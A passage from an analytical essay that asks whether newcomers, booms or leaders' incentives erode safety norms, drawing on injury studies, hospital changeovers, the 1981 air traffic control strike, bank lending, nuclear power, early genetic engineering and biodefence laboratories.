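People who worry about newcomers can accept most of this and reply that pressure does more harm when staff are inexperienced. Suppose an experienced crew makes ten serious errors a year and inspectors miss one in ten, so one gets through. If newcomers double the number of errors, two get through. If instead a rush makes inspectors miss one in five, two also get through. If both happen, inspectors miss one in five of 20 errors, and four get through.

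Removing either cause would then prevent two of the three extra faults. Asking whether newcomers or managers deserve most of the blame makes little sense, because each cause makes the other worse. Pressure also uses up the time veterans would spend teaching, and newcomers find it harder to refuse a rushed job when they are unsure what the job requires. This may partly explain why new workers have higher injury rates.

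Managers control the pace of hiring as well as the pace of work, so defenders of the leadership view can also blame them for any harm that newcomers do. But if every decision to recruit quickly counts as a failure of leadership, that harm is the leaders' fault by definition, and no evidence could distinguish this view from the view that newcomers dilute norms. The leadership view is worth testing only in a narrower form, in which norms weaken because leaders reward speed or output more than before.

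### Caution should follow the rewards

In that form, the view predicts that norms will change when leaders' incentives change, whatever the share of newcomers. Veterans and recruits should start skipping checks at about the same time, and norms should also decline on teams that hired nobody. The change could also be fast. Leaders can alter a bonus or a commitment in a day, as Anthropic's leaders did when they dropped their unilateral commitments to pause in February 2026, whereas newcomers need months to become a large share of the staff.

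The view also predicts that norms can recover without a slowdown in hiring. After the door-plug accident, federal regulators required a plan from Boeing, and the company chose six measures of its factories' health, including employees' proficiency and the amount of work left unfinished when an aircraft leaves the factory. According to the NTSB, Boeing changed these measures to focus more on risk and less on production. If rewards drive conduct, both veterans and newcomers should fail to record removals less often once managers are held accountable for the new measures. Boeing also rewrote its removal procedure and added training, so fewer missing records would not prove that the new measures were responsible.

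A better test would compare teams' caution before and after their managers' targets changed, using teams with similar training and similar shares of newcomers. If caution changes with the targets in every team, leaders' incentives are the more likely cause.

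## Are newcomers and boom years more dangerous?

The dilution and selection views both assume that newcomers cause more harm than the people they join, and that a boom makes things worse by bringing in more of them. The leadership view does not need this assumption. Hardly anyone has kept long records of safety norms, but governments and insurers have counted injuries and deaths for decades, so the assumption is easier to test than the views that depend on it.

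### The first month in a job

Breslin and Smith (2006), in *Trial by fire*, found that workers in Ontario, Canada, who were in their first month in a job were more than four times as likely to claim for an injury that kept them off work as those with over a year in the job. They combined claims from the board that insures about two-thirds of the province's workforce with a labour force survey to calculate claim rates by time in the job. Risk fell with time in the job at every age, and the analysis allowed for sex, occupation and industry.

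In *Examining job tenure and lost-time claim rates in Ontario, Canada*, Morassaei, Breslin and colleagues studied 549,829 claims from 1999 to 2008 and found a claim-rate ratio of 3.21 for workers in their first month on the job. Among men, after adjustment for age, type of work and year, the ratio was 3.17 in the first month and 1.46 in months nine to twelve. Injury rates in Ontario fell over that decade, but the rate for workers in their first month stayed well above everyone else's.

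The first month raised the risk most for workers aged 45 and over, so youthful carelessness does not explain why new workers are hurt more often. Many of these older workers had presumably held other jobs. Morassaei and colleagues suggest that employers may give older recruits more dangerous tasks because they wrongly assume the recruits already know the work. Hazardous assignments could explain part of the effect at other ages too. New workers' injuries more often involved machinery, tools and falls, and less often overexertion. That pattern could arise because new workers were unfamiliar with the equipment or because they were given more dangerous jobs.

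The Institute for Work and Health, a Canadian research body, reviewed six sound studies of acute injuries in the first year of a job. Four found a higher risk and two did not.

Experience gained elsewhere also helps. Bena, Giraudo and colleagues (2013) found in *Job tenure and work injuries* that among workers over 30 in Italy, those with more than five years' previous experience had a lower risk of injury. A recruit from a similar job is therefore probably less of a risk than one who is new to the whole industry, as many of Boeing's were after the pandemic. Being new had a smaller effect in Italy than in Ontario, though the comparison was different. According to a summary in WorkCare's *New Employees Who Get Injured More Likely to Have Recurrences*, the risk in the first six months was 41% higher than for workers past two years among people under 30, and 22% higher among those over 40.

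A threefold risk in the first month has a limited effect on a field's overall injury rate, because few people are in their first month at any time. They make up about 2% of a field with an entry rate of 0.2 and about 6% of one that doubles every year, by the earlier formula for length of service. If they get hurt 3.2 times as often as veterans, and people in the rest of their first year get hurt twice as often as veterans, injuries per worker would be 36% higher in the field that doubles. If a boom raises the injury rate by much more than that, the larger share of newcomers is probably not the only cause.

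### Booms and recessions

Reported accident rates rise in booms and fall in recessions, as we would expect if rapid growth eroded safety. But Boone and van Ours (2006), in *Are recessions good for workplace safety?*, offered a different explanation. A worker who strains his back but can carry on may not tell his employer when other jobs are scarce, if he thinks that reporting an injury will put him first in line for dismissal. A death can't go unreported in this way, so Boone and van Ours compared fatal accidents with less serious ones.

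The estimates use 314 yearly observations from 16 countries and allow for lasting differences between countries and for each country's own trend. They imply that when unemployment doubles, reported non-fatal accidents fall by about 20%. Deaths fall by only 2%, which is statistically indistinguishable from no change. Accident reports were also more closely tied to unemployment in countries with low unemployment benefits, where losing a job means losing more income.

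Boone and van Ours also tested the inexperience explanation. If new hires cause accidents, both deaths and injuries should increase in years when employment grows quickly, but neither did. Longer working hours made no difference either, although they were associated with more non-fatal accidents in a smaller set of harmonised European data.

Austrian records show more directly that workers fear reporting accidents. In *Recessions Are Bad for Workplace Safety*, Boone, van Ours and colleagues (2011) found that workers who reported an accident were more likely to lose their jobs later. Workers also reported fewer moderate accidents when they had reason to expect dismissals at their firm.

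This is a good reason to use death counts rather than injury reports when comparing a boom with a slump. It may also mean the Ontario figures understate the danger of the first month, since people new to a job are easy to dismiss.

The finding that hiring made no difference is less informative about a booming field, because national employment rarely grows by more than a few per cent a year. In the illustration above, raising the entry rate from 0.2 to 0.23 adds only about 2% to injuries per worker, and national statistics are too noisy to show such a small change.

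### Oil workers in North Dakota

North Dakota's oil industry grew much faster than any national economy. Its workforce rose from 5,051 people in 2005 to 40,856 in 2011, according to Insurance Journal (2014), or about 42% a year. The World's *Oil Boom and Worker Deaths* (2014) reports that truck drivers could earn as much as $90,000. The boom therefore combined high pay with an influx of inexperienced people.

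EHS Today's *Shale Gas Boom Driving Workplace Fatalities Higher in North Dakota* gives a death rate of 104 per 100,000 workers in the state's mining, oil and gas sector in 2012, more than six times the national rate. KUNC's *North Dakota Tops Oil and Gas States in Fatalities* (2014) gives rates for oil and gas workers over 2011 and 2012 of 75 per 100,000 in North Dakota, 37.5 in West Virginia, 14.2 in Colorado and 8.1 in Wyoming.

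Being new to the job can explain only a little of this. If 10% of the workforce also left each year, growth at North Dakota's pace would raise injuries in the illustration by 17% compared with a field whose entry rate is 0.2. But the state's death rate was twice West Virginia's and five times Colorado's. Being new may raise the risk of death more than the risk of injury, but the difference would have to be enormous to produce gaps of that size.

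Overcrowded roads are one explanation other than inexperience, since they endanger experienced drivers too. Claims Journal (2014) reports that 40 of the 65 people who died at work in North Dakota in 2012, in all industries, died in transport incidents, and that the extra traffic had strained the state's roads.

The kind of work may matter even more. Inside Energy, a reporting project, calculated deaths per 100 active drilling rigs as well as per worker, and the per-rig rate hardly differed between states. During a boom, more of the workforce drills new wells and less of it tends old ones, and drilling is probably more dangerous. If so, North Dakota's oil workers died more often because more of them were doing dangerous work, not because they did the same work less carefully.

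Thin federal oversight is a weaker explanation. Prairie Public's *Dark Side of the Boom Part 1* (2014) points out that oil and gas has no equivalent of the agency that investigates every miner's death, but that was also true in Colorado and Wyoming.

All these rates rest on small numbers. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (2019) reports that the state's deaths in mining, oil and gas rose from four in 2016 to seven in 2017, a change that chance could easily produce. *Is The Oil Boom A Serial Killer?*, from the political website Say Anything Blog, calculates that deaths per new well fell by 73% between 2006 and 2014, but this figure calls for the same caution. Deaths doubled to about 12 over that period, while the number of wells increased more than sevenfold. The formalisation view predicts a fall in harm per unit of activity, but quicker drilling would also produce one, since each well would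 then expose workers to danger for less time.

### Hospitals when new doctors start

Hospitals provide a cleaner test because new doctors arrive on a fixed date and replace others who are moving on. Their arrival does not coincide with higher pay, a larger workforce or a rush of new patients.

In England, most junior doctors start new posts on the first Wednesday in August. *Early In-Hospital Mortality following Trainee Doctors' First Day at Work* (Jen, Bottle and colleagues, 2009) compared emergency patients admitted on that day with those admitted on the last Wednesday in July, using 299,741 admissions over nine years. Within a week, 1.44% of the July patients and 1.51% of the August patients had died, a difference of about one death in every 1,450 admissions. After adjustment for patients' age, other illnesses and circumstances, the odds of death were 6% higher in August, a result of borderline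 statistical significance.

New doctors may not be the reason. Hospitals admitted fewer emergency patients on the August date every year, so those they did admit may have been sicker in ways the records do not show. Induction sessions also take doctors away from the wards. But some hospitals arrange extra senior cover that week, which would hide some of the effect of inexperience.

US researchers can deal with some of these problems by using hospitals without trainees as a comparison. In *July effect in hospitalized cirrhosis patients*, Celdir, Wehby and colleagues (2025) looked at about 102,000 admissions of people with advanced liver disease in May and in July, when American trainees change over. The change in deaths between the two months was about the same in teaching hospitals as elsewhere (odds ratio 1.01, 95% interval 0.88 to 1.16). Stays in teaching hospitals became 3% longer relative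 to other hospitals, and 19% longer for patients with severe complications, mostly because stays elsewhere got shorter. Celdir and colleagues therefore treat this result with caution.

*A nationwide retrospective study of the July effect* found no significant rise in deaths from upper-gut bleeding either (odds ratio 1.10, interval 0.86 to 1.40). Both intervals are wide enough to include England's 6%, so neither study contradicts the English one.

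Reviews of the research disagree for much the same reason. *A systematic review of the effects of residency training on patient outcomes* counted 19 studies of the changeover, of which 14 found no difference. Young and colleagues (2011), in *July effect*, reviewed 39 studies and concluded that deaths increase, since the larger and better-designed studies were more likely to find a rise. Small studies would usually miss an effect of a few per cent.

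The effect is probably real, but it is tiny compared with the threefold risk that new workers themselves face. Many of these patients would have died whoever treated them. Senior doctors and nurses also catch some of a trainee's mistakes before they harm the patient, while a new machinist may have nobody close enough to step in.

Most of the studies that Young and colleagues reviewed did not take supervision into account, although it may matter more than experience. *A Nationwide Study of the “July Effect” Concerning Postpartum Hemorrhage* found that the odds of heavy bleeding after childbirth in US teaching hospitals were highest from October to December, not in the first three months of the training year. One suggested reason is that trainees are supervised less by then. If that is right, the danger is greatest when seniors relax their checks on trainees, even though by that point they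 have more experience.

### Air traffic control after 1981

The NTSB's *Air Traffic Control System* records that about 11,400 of the 17,272 air traffic controllers in the United States went on strike on 3 August 1981. President Reagan dismissed those who refused to return. The number of fully qualified controllers fell from 13,200 to about 3,400, according to *Aviation Safety* (1986), a report by Congress's auditors, the GAO. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had to rebuild the workforce, and 13,400 candidates had entered its academy by late 1985.

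No wave of accidents followed. *Impact of Air Traffic Controllers' Strike on the Safety of National Airspace*, a study for the FAA, found that controllers made fewer recorded errors per operation in the year after the strike than before it. But this is weak evidence that newcomers are safe. Full qualification had taken four to five years, and it still took about half that time after the government relaxed its requirements, so the fully qualified controllers in the summer of 1982 were mostly people who had not gone on strike. The FAA had also cut traffic by about a fifth.

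The real test came as traffic returned and trainees took on more of the work.

| | Before the strike | 1985 |
|---|---|---|
| Fully qualified controllers | 13,200 | 8,300 |
| Trainee controllers | 3,000 | 4,200 |
| Overtime in a year | 377,000 hours | 908,000 hours |
| Flights handled at 74 major facilities, January to June | 26 million | 28 million |

GAO surveyed controllers, supervisors and managers at those 74 facilities. Some trainees were learning from other trainees. One controller who had been fully qualified for only eight months was already training a second student, and had not wanted to train either. Seventy-two percent of supervisors said the shortage of qualified controllers was harming safety, though most respondents still rated the system's overall safety as adequate or better. In January 1982, the Flight Safety Foundation, an independent body, had judged the system as safe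 as it was before the strike. After reviewing GAO's 1985 findings, it concluded that this was no longer true.

We cannot tell from the available counts of dangerous incidents whether newcomers and boom years are more dangerous. In California, pilots reported 76 near-collisions in 1982 and 188 in 1985, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Close Calls Increase in State Skies* (1986). The FAA changed its reporting procedure in 1985, as the Congressional Research Service's *Aviation Safety* (1987) explains, so that year's figure is not comparable with earlier ones. Reports had already risen to 134 in 1984, but traffic had been increasing too.

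Even if safety did decline, inexperience was only one of several possible causes. Controllers were working far more overtime, and first-line supervisors spent more than a third of their time directing aircraft instead of supervising. The FAA had also chosen to let traffic return before it had enough controllers. GAO recommended limiting flights again until the number of qualified controllers recovered, which would have reduced the danger whether it came from inexperience, fatigue or a lack of supervision.

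### Banks that lend fast

Rapid growth at a bank need not injure anyone, but the bank's financial accounts show how its risks turned out. In *Why Does Fast Loan Growth Predict Poor Performance for Banks?*, Fahlenbrach, Prilmeier and Stulz (2018) used data from 1973 to 2014 to sort US banks by their loan growth over three years and follow their share prices for the next three. Shares of the fastest-growing quarter underperformed those of the slowest-growing quarter by more than 12 percentage points and were more likely to crash.

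Fahlenbrach and colleagues report that the fast-growing lenders set aside less money to cover bad loans during their growth than other banks did. Afterwards they earned less on their assets and had to increase those reserves. The trouble came from growth in lending, since banks whose other assets grew fast did not go on to perform poorly. The strain of absorbing another company was not the cause either, because loans acquired through mergers did not turn out as badly.

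This is closer to evidence about caution than a count of injuries is. Setting money aside for losses is a precaution, and the banks set aside less as their risks increased. Low reserves also make profits look better while the boom lasts, so a fast-growing bank can appear to be doing well when it is in most danger. An accident rate would give an earlier warning in a field where harm is immediate, but not in one where harm takes years to appear, as it does with bad loans.

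Newcomers may have had little to do with it. A bank that wants to lend much more has to accept borrowers it would once have refused, just as an oil company in a boom may drill on worse sites. Experienced loan officers would face the same weaker applicants. Fahlenbrach and colleagues think the banks were too optimistic about their loans, and that analysts and investors made the same mistake. If so, the optimism probably did not start with new staff. But the study did not measure how many of the banks' staff were new, so it cannot show whether veterans would have been less optimistic.

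### From a hurt newcomer to a weaker norm

None of these studies measures the strength of a safety norm, and newcomers can get hurt through lack of skill alone. Better evidence would be the injury rate among veterans who don't work alongside newcomers, since a newcomer's mistake can injure a careful colleague. That rate should stay the same if newcomers merely lack skill, but rise if the norm is weakening and veterans begin to skip precautions too.

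New companies provide a rough check, because everyone there is a recent hire and the companies have had little time to form their own habits. *Is Occupational Injury Risk Higher at New Firms?* cites research by Tompa and Fang, who found that Ontario firms had 13% more lost-workday injuries in their first two years. That increase is smaller than expected from the first-month figures, even without any added effect from a weak culture. This may be because new firms hire experienced people or report fewer of their injuries.

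Some newcomers know the safety rules but break them. *Active learning and sector-specific simulations mitigate the first-month injury risk*, a review of research on young workers, describes Canadian apprentices who often sidestepped safety rules to meet production demands, unless experienced coworkers showed them how to work both safely and fast enough. This is a problem of norms as well as skill, and it arises only when pressure from above is combined with a shortage of experienced coworkers.

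Air traffic control provides rare direct evidence of how a norm fares during an influx of newcomers. Controllers were supposed to report their own errors. Investigators for the NTSB's *Safety Recommendation(s) A-83-35 through -43* (1983) checked stored radar tracks and voice recordings and found that aircraft had come too close together without anyone filing a report. Controllers admitted that many errors went unreported. The NTSB blamed a system that usually punished controllers who reported their errors, and supervisors who were too busy directing traffic to notice them.

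But controllers had also failed to report errors before the strike, when more than 80% of them were fully qualified. Recruits hired after 1981 could not have started the habit, though they may well have learned it from the veterans who stayed.

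## Three fields that grew fast: nuclear power, genetic engineering and biodefence

American nuclear power, genetic engineering, and laboratory research on germs that could serve as weapons, like air traffic control, left enough of a record to compare how cautious people were before and after newcomers arrived. For each field, we can ask how fast it grew, who joined and why, what norms they found, what changed, and who corrected the problems.

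### Nuclear power

American utilities ordered 20 reactors in 1966, 31 in 1967 and about 40 in 1973. The number in operation rose from 20 at the end of 1970 to 70 at the end of 1978, or about 17% a year. The most important newcomers were companies. Dozens of utilities bought reactors because manufacturers promised cheap electricity, and most had only run other kinds of power station before. High salaries did little to drive this growth, so it is a poor test of the selection view.

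Before the boom, the main norm was to design reactors with generous safety margins. *No Undue Risk*, a history from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), explains that the NRC's predecessor, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), set few firm rules at first. The AEC had to promote nuclear power as well as regulate it, and did not want to stifle a young industry. Large margins made up for the lack of data. But the AEC concentrated on design and construction, and had no comprehensive system for regulating how utilities ran their plants.

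The boom soon overloaded the regulators. Between 1965 and 1970, the AEC's regulatory staff grew by about half while its caseload grew sevenfold, so each employee had almost five times as much work. The agency still wrote more rules, including a set of design principles in 1971, and made owners improve existing plants. By 1976, one small plant at Humboldt Bay in California had received orders for 64 safety upgrades. But hearings on emergency cooling systems in 1973 damaged the AEC's reputation. Critics said its promotional work had interfered with safety research, and newspapers reported that it had harassed employees who wanted stricter standards. Congress broke up the AEC in 1975 and gave regulation to a new agency, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC).

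The US Navy had also expanded its nuclear fleet quickly, from one submarine in 1955 to 26 by 1962. Admiral Hyman Rickover, who ran its reactor programme for more than three decades, personally interviewed officers who wanted to join. Recruits trained for about a year, half of it on a working reactor on land. The navy lost two nuclear submarines in the 1960s, but it has never reported a reactor accident. Its record suggests that rapid growth need not make people less careful when one demanding organisation selects and trains them all. Utilities would have found this hard to copy because they had to compete for staff and sell electricity.

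On 28 March 1979, pumps failed at Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, which had been in commercial service for three months. The reactor shut down and a relief valve opened, as designed, but the valve stuck open and cooling water escaped. A control-room light indicated only that the valve had received a signal to close, and the operators thought it had closed. They believed the system contained too much water and cut back the emergency supply. About half the core melted. Little radiation escaped, and most studies have found no effect on local people's health.

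All four operators on duty in the Three Mile Island control room had served in the nuclear navy and held NRC licences. Their training had taught them never to let the pressuriser, a tank that controls the pressure of the cooling water, fill up completely. Following that rule, they cut off water that the core needed. A growing field would normally welcome recruits from a stricter one, but these men had learned a precaution that was dangerous in this situation. They were in much the same position as the members of March's simulated organisation whose beliefs had gone out of date.

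President Carter appointed a commission, led by the mathematician John Kemeny, to investigate the Three Mile Island accident. It found that the operators' training might have been adequate for normal running but had paid too little attention to serious accidents. One manufacturer's head of training told the commission that his most important improvement had been to stop engineers from teaching operators, because engineers could not explain things clearly. Kemeny, quoted in MIT Technology Review, said the commission had found "one of the most horrendous 'people problems'" it had ever encountered. The commission wanted attitudes to change at the NRC as well as in the industry. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Key Reactor Accidents, Incidents, and Anomalies* lists four main themes in its recommendations, none of them about equipment: management involvement, norms, learning from experience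 and professionalism.

Experienced people and organisations had also discounted a clear warning, as happened with *Challenger*'s O-rings. In September 1977 a relief valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators there had made the same mistake. That reactor was running at low power and was not harmed. An engineer at the manufacturer warned colleagues that the outcome could be much worse at full power, but the company did not pass the warning on to its other customers. GAO's *Three Mile Island* (1980), a review of eight investigations, reports that the NRC had known about many of the deficiencies behind the accident for some time but had not considered most of them important.

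### How the nuclear industry policed itself

Before the end of 1979, the utilities set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another's plants. They chose Dennis Wilkinson, who had commanded the navy's first nuclear submarine, as its first head. INPO sends each plant a team of inspectors, many of which include staff from other utilities, and keeps its reports confidential. Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power* describes a yearly conference where chief executives see all the plants ranked from best to worst. The executives have good reason to press the worst performers to improve, because a disaster at one plant could ruin the whole industry. Rees (1994) named his book *Hostages of Each Other* after this shared danger and judged the industry's self-regulation a surprising success.

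The plants did become more reliable. American reactors produced 56% of their maximum possible output in 1980 and about 90% in 2002, partly because they broke down less often. A reliable plant is not necessarily a safe one, but fewer breakdowns mean fewer emergencies that operators could mishandle.

INPO deserves only part of the credit. After the accident, the NRC permanently stationed inspectors at every commercial plant and paid more attention to human error. Growth also slowed, from 17% a year in the 1970s to about 5% in the 1980s, so any dilution should have started to fade even without INPO. The Nation's *After Three Mile Island* gives more credit to the protest movements, whose members learned enough engineering and law to identify faults at individual plants.

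Peer pressure also needed a regulator's backing. INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years, but its owner replaced the senior managers only after the NRC shut the plant in 1987 because operators had been sleeping on duty. In 2002, workers at Davis-Besse found that leaking acid had eaten most of the way through the reactor's steel lid. According to the NRC's history, this raised serious questions about the plant's safety culture. The American industry had stopped growing by then, so an influx of newcomers cannot explain the lapse.

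Nuclear power provides some of the best evidence for the formalisation view, because a large industry could afford a full-time oversight body. But effective supervision of how utilities ran their plants came 13 years after the first big wave of orders, and it took a partial meltdown to bring it about. Dilution helps to explain the years before 1979 if we apply the idea to companies, because too many utilities were new to reactors at once and the few people who understood the hazards were busy approving designs.

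### Genetic engineering: a pause that colleagues agreed

In the early 1970s a few laboratories, mainly in California, learned to join DNA from different organisms and copy it inside bacteria. Nobody knew whether bacteria carrying genes from a tumour virus, for example, could make people ill. In July 1974 the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg and his colleagues published a letter asking scientists to hold off on giving bacteria antibiotic-resistance genes that their species did not already have, and on linking DNA from animal viruses to plasmids, the small rings of DNA that carry genes into bacteria. As far as anyone knows, researchers everywhere complied, although no law required them to.

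Cobb (2025), in *Money and murder*, counts about 150 people at the meeting that followed in February 1975 at Asilomar, on the Californian coast. Most were American scientists, and the group was small enough that many knew one another's work. They agreed to resume most experiments with precautions matched to the estimated risk, and to keep putting off the most dangerous ones.

The organisers got agreement partly by keeping the agenda narrow. According to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, they ruled out discussion of altering human genes and of weapons. They considered inviting the MIT biologist Ethan Signer, but he wanted to talk about eugenics and who would control the research, and they did not invite him. Some participants felt that even the precautions against technical risks reflected who was in the room. The microbiologist Stanley Falkow complained that the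 strictest prohibitions fell on people who worked with microorganisms because virologists had dominated the discussion.

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued formal guidelines in 1976. They were binding only on institutions that received NIH funding, so private companies could ignore them.

### Company money and the breach in San Francisco

Commercial interest in the field preceded the rules. In November 1974, four months after Berg's letter, Stanford applied for a patent on the basic gene-cloning method, naming Stanley Cohen of Stanford and Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) as the inventors. Stanford officials discussed how it would look to seek a patent while advising other scientists to go slow. Two of the inventors' co-authors refused to sign away their claims. In April 1976 Boyer and a venture capitalist founded Genentech, which spent an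 early investment of $100,000 on insulin research in Boyer's university laboratory.

Another UCSF laboratory, under Howard Goodman, was trying to clone an insulin gene. In January 1977 Axel Ullrich, a postdoctoral researcher there, began using a plasmid that the NIH had approved but not yet certified. He mistakenly believed that approval was enough to allow its use. A colleague used the same plasmid to clone the gene for rat growth hormone.

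The laboratory discovered the breach on 4 February but carried on working with the cloned genes and did not destroy them until 19 March. These dates do not support the researchers' claim, reported by the Harvard Crimson (1977), that they had destroyed the material as soon as they realised their error. After destroying the genes, the researchers repeated the work with a certified plasmid and announced their success in May. UCSF's review board did not hear about the breach for months, and the university investigated only after rumours had spread. An observer studying Boyer's laboratory at the time wrote that among the young scientists there "it seemed almost chic not to know the NIH rules."

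The experiment created no hazard, and the certified plasmid the laboratory switched to was less safe than the one it had to give up, so the rule did not reflect the danger in this case. The delay in reporting was a more worrying failure. Ullrich may have misunderstood the rules, as newcomers do, but the senior scientists knew about the breach well before the public did, and they were racing rivals at Harvard and elsewhere. That fits the view that competition and leadership erode norms.

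Company money is less clearly to blame. The UCSF microbiologist David Martin complained about "capitalism sticking its nose into the lab", but the breach happened in a university laboratory that was competing with Genentech. Genentech found a way to avoid the hazard. Boyer had seen breaches disrupt other projects and did not want to work in the high-security laboratory that cloning the human gene would have required. In February 1977 he arranged for chemists at a Californian hospital to synthesise an insulin gene. The guidelines were strictest about unknown fragments of animal and viral DNA, so they largely did not apply to an artificial gene with a known sequence. Genentech's scientists and their partners used the method to make human insulin in bacteria in 1978.

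Genentech could take this shortcut because it wanted a product to sell. *Sources of Medical Technology* (1995) attributes the company's success to how much its goals differed from those of the competing university departments. An academic who wanted to understand the natural gene had more reason to clone it. Here the search for profit led to a safer experiment, which neither the selection view nor the leadership view would predict.

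### Erosion or learning?

The NIH began to relax its guidelines in late 1978. In his memoir, Fredrickson, its director at the time, dates their "winding down" to the period between 1979 and 1981. Relaxing them would count as erosion only if the NIH had no good reason to think the hazard was smaller than people had feared.

There were several reasons for this. Researchers had discovered that the genes of higher organisms contain interruptions, called introns, which bacteria cannot remove, so bacteria are unlikely to make working animal proteins by accident. The weakened strain of bacteria that laboratories used did badly in the human gut. In a direct test, scientists exposed mice to bacteria carrying the DNA of a mouse virus, which caused no infection or far less than the virus itself. Gene cloning later became routine in laboratories worldwide, and it has caused no known epidemic of the kind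 people at Asilomar had feared.

However, the people who judged this evidence stood to gain from looser rules. The microbiologist Roy Curtiss pointed out in 1976 that scientists who did such experiments had a stake in the guidelines. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* argues that efforts to promote private ownership of the technology contributed to the relaxation. Some of the scientists had also turned against the exercise. According to Distillations, a history of science magazine, James Watson called the pause "a silly emotional response", although he had signed the letter that proposed it. Berg wrote in 1977 that the episode had become "nightmarish and disastrous" for him and many of his colleagues.

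Timing helps separate learning from self-interest. By 1979 the NIH had evidence that would have justified looser rules regardless of who benefited, so the relaxation was mostly a result of learning. The UCSF researchers had much less evidence in February 1977, when they kept working with clones they knew broke the guidelines. Their concealment looks more like competition eroding a norm.

Growth probably played a small part in either. Nobody counted the field's members, but cloning spread from a few laboratories to become a standard method in under ten years. Most newcomers were trained biologists who could learn it from colleagues, and by the early 1980s they also had a popular laboratory manual.

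### Biodefence after the anthrax letters

In September and October 2001, somebody posted letters containing anthrax spores to two US senators and several news organisations, and five people died. The federal government was soon spending $1 billion a year on new biodefence research, and much of this work needed high-containment laboratories. American guidelines sort laboratories into four biosafety levels, and the top two count as high containment. Level 3 is for germs such as anthrax, which can spread through the air and cause serious or fatal disease, and Level 4 is for viruses such as Ebola. The country had begun to build more of these laboratories in the 1990s, as GAO's *High-Containment Laboratories* (2013) notes, but construction sped up after the attacks.

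Because part of the field handled especially dangerous germs and toxins, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) regulated it. GAO's *High-Containment Laboratories* (2009) gives the following figures for that part.

| | 2004 | 2008 |
|---|---|---|
| Level 3 laboratories | 415 | 1,362 |
| Organisations that ran them | 150 | 242 |
| People with approved access, including support staff | 8,335 | 10,365 |
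| Inspectors | 25 | 28 |
| Budget of the CDC's oversight programme | $14.2 million | $12.1 million |

The number of laboratories grew by about 35% a year, but the number of people with access rose by less than 6% a year. If 10% of those people also left each year, there would still have been about six veterans for every newcomer, so dilution should have been mild on average. New sites may still have had trouble, because an experienced scientist at an army laboratory cannot correct a beginner at a university a thousand miles away. The number of approved people per laboratory fell from 20 in 2004 to fewer than eight in 2008, though these figures are rough because a "laboratory" could be one room or several. The number of laboratories per inspector rose from 17 to 49, much faster growth than that of the workforce.

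No one knew how many high-containment laboratories the United States had. GAO surveyed 12 federal agencies, and none was responsible for keeping count. Level 3 laboratories that did not handle the listed germs did not have to register, whereas in Britain new laboratories of this kind had to notify the safety regulator before starting work. The United States also had no national training standard or certificate for laboratory staff, so GAO could learn little about new staff. Nobody had the data to tell whether new laboratories were more dangerous than old ones.

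### The insider and the older laboratories

In August 2008 the FBI named Bruce Ivins as the sender of the anthrax letters. He had worked for 28 years at the army's infectious disease laboratory at Fort Detrick, Maryland. He had died of a drug overdose a week earlier, so no court ever tested the case. In 2011 an expert panel of the National Academy of Sciences concluded that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the spores had come from. If the FBI was right, an experienced insider carried out the attack that set off the biodefence expansion, and long service does not guarantee that a scientist can be trusted. GAO points out that he would have been one rogue scientist among several thousand people over about 60 years. His case tells us almost nothing about how common such people are.

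Fort Detrick also offers rare evidence of safety norms before the boom. In December 2001 a colleague told Ivins that she might have been exposed to anthrax. He tested the shared office and cleaned her desk and computer, but did not record this or tell his superiors. An army inspection the following spring found lax safety procedures, undertrained junior staff supervising safety, and inadequately reported exposures. Fort Detrick was one of only two places in the country to have run level 4 laboratories for most of the previous half-century. Its reporting norm was already weak, so newcomers hired after 2001 could not have eroded it.

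Something similar happened at Texas A&M University. In February 2006 a worker there helped with an experiment that turned *Brucella*, a bacterium that causes fever and can infect the nervous system, into an airborne mist. She caught the disease while cleaning the chamber afterwards. Federal inspectors visited 13 days later and noticed nothing, and her doctor at first thought she had flu. Doctors identified the infection in April, and she told the university. Federal rules required Texas A&M to report the infection immediately, but it did so only a year later, after an independent watchdog group found the case in documents obtained under the state's freedom of information law.

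The worker had a doctorate in microbiology and had directed a lower-security laboratory for five years. GAO suggests that her experience handling tuberculosis may have given her a false sense of security. The university had not trained her to work with *Brucella* and had no authorisation for her to do so. Much like the navy veterans at Three Mile Island, she had experience of dangerous work but was new to this particular hazard.

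Inspectors also found that several other staff had raised levels of antibodies to the bacterium that causes Q fever, which suggested they had been exposed. The university had not reported these cases either. It later argued that an exposure should count only once somebody had symptoms, and stopped reporting raised antibody levels on their own. The regulators disagreed. GAO blamed the failures on slack training and a culture in which people were reluctant to be open about problems. It thought only the organisation's leaders and a persistent regulator could change that culture.

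In June 2014 the CDC disclosed that dozens of its employees might have been exposed to live anthrax, because staff at one of its laboratories had sent out samples they wrongly believed were dead. Nobody fell ill. The next month the agency revealed that another of its laboratories had contaminated a sample of mild bird flu with a deadly strain and shipped it to the Department of Agriculture. Staff at the flu laboratory had known about the contamination for about six weeks before the agency's leaders heard. Also in July, staff on the NIH campus found vials of smallpox that had been in a storeroom since the 1950s.

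The CDC stopped shipping hazardous biological materials from its high-security laboratories. Safety+Health's *High-containment labs need oversight, GAO says* reports that a new GAO review, released days later, again found no federal body in charge of planning and overseeing such laboratories. In 2016 GAO was still asking eight departments to improve their policies and oversight. Six agreed with all its recommendations, and two said that some required no further action.

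The CDC was one of the oldest institutions in the field and inspected everyone else's laboratories, so its failures, like those at Fort Detrick, count against the simple explanation that inexperienced newcomers let standards slip. Biodefence fits the leadership view better, since officials paid for hundreds of laboratories without deciding who would oversee them, and managers had reasons to keep accidents quiet. It also poses a problem for the formalisation view, because the rules grew stricter on paper after 2001 but funding for inspection did not keep up with the number of laboratories.

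Laboratories had much less reason than nuclear plant operators to police one another. Utilities expected an accident at any nuclear plant to threaten their own reactors, but an infection at one university rarely closed a laboratory at another. Most laboratory accidents hurt nobody outside the building, and experts told GAO that many probably went unrecorded for that reason. Institutions that reported an accident risked bad publicity and losing research grants.

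### What three chosen cases cannot show

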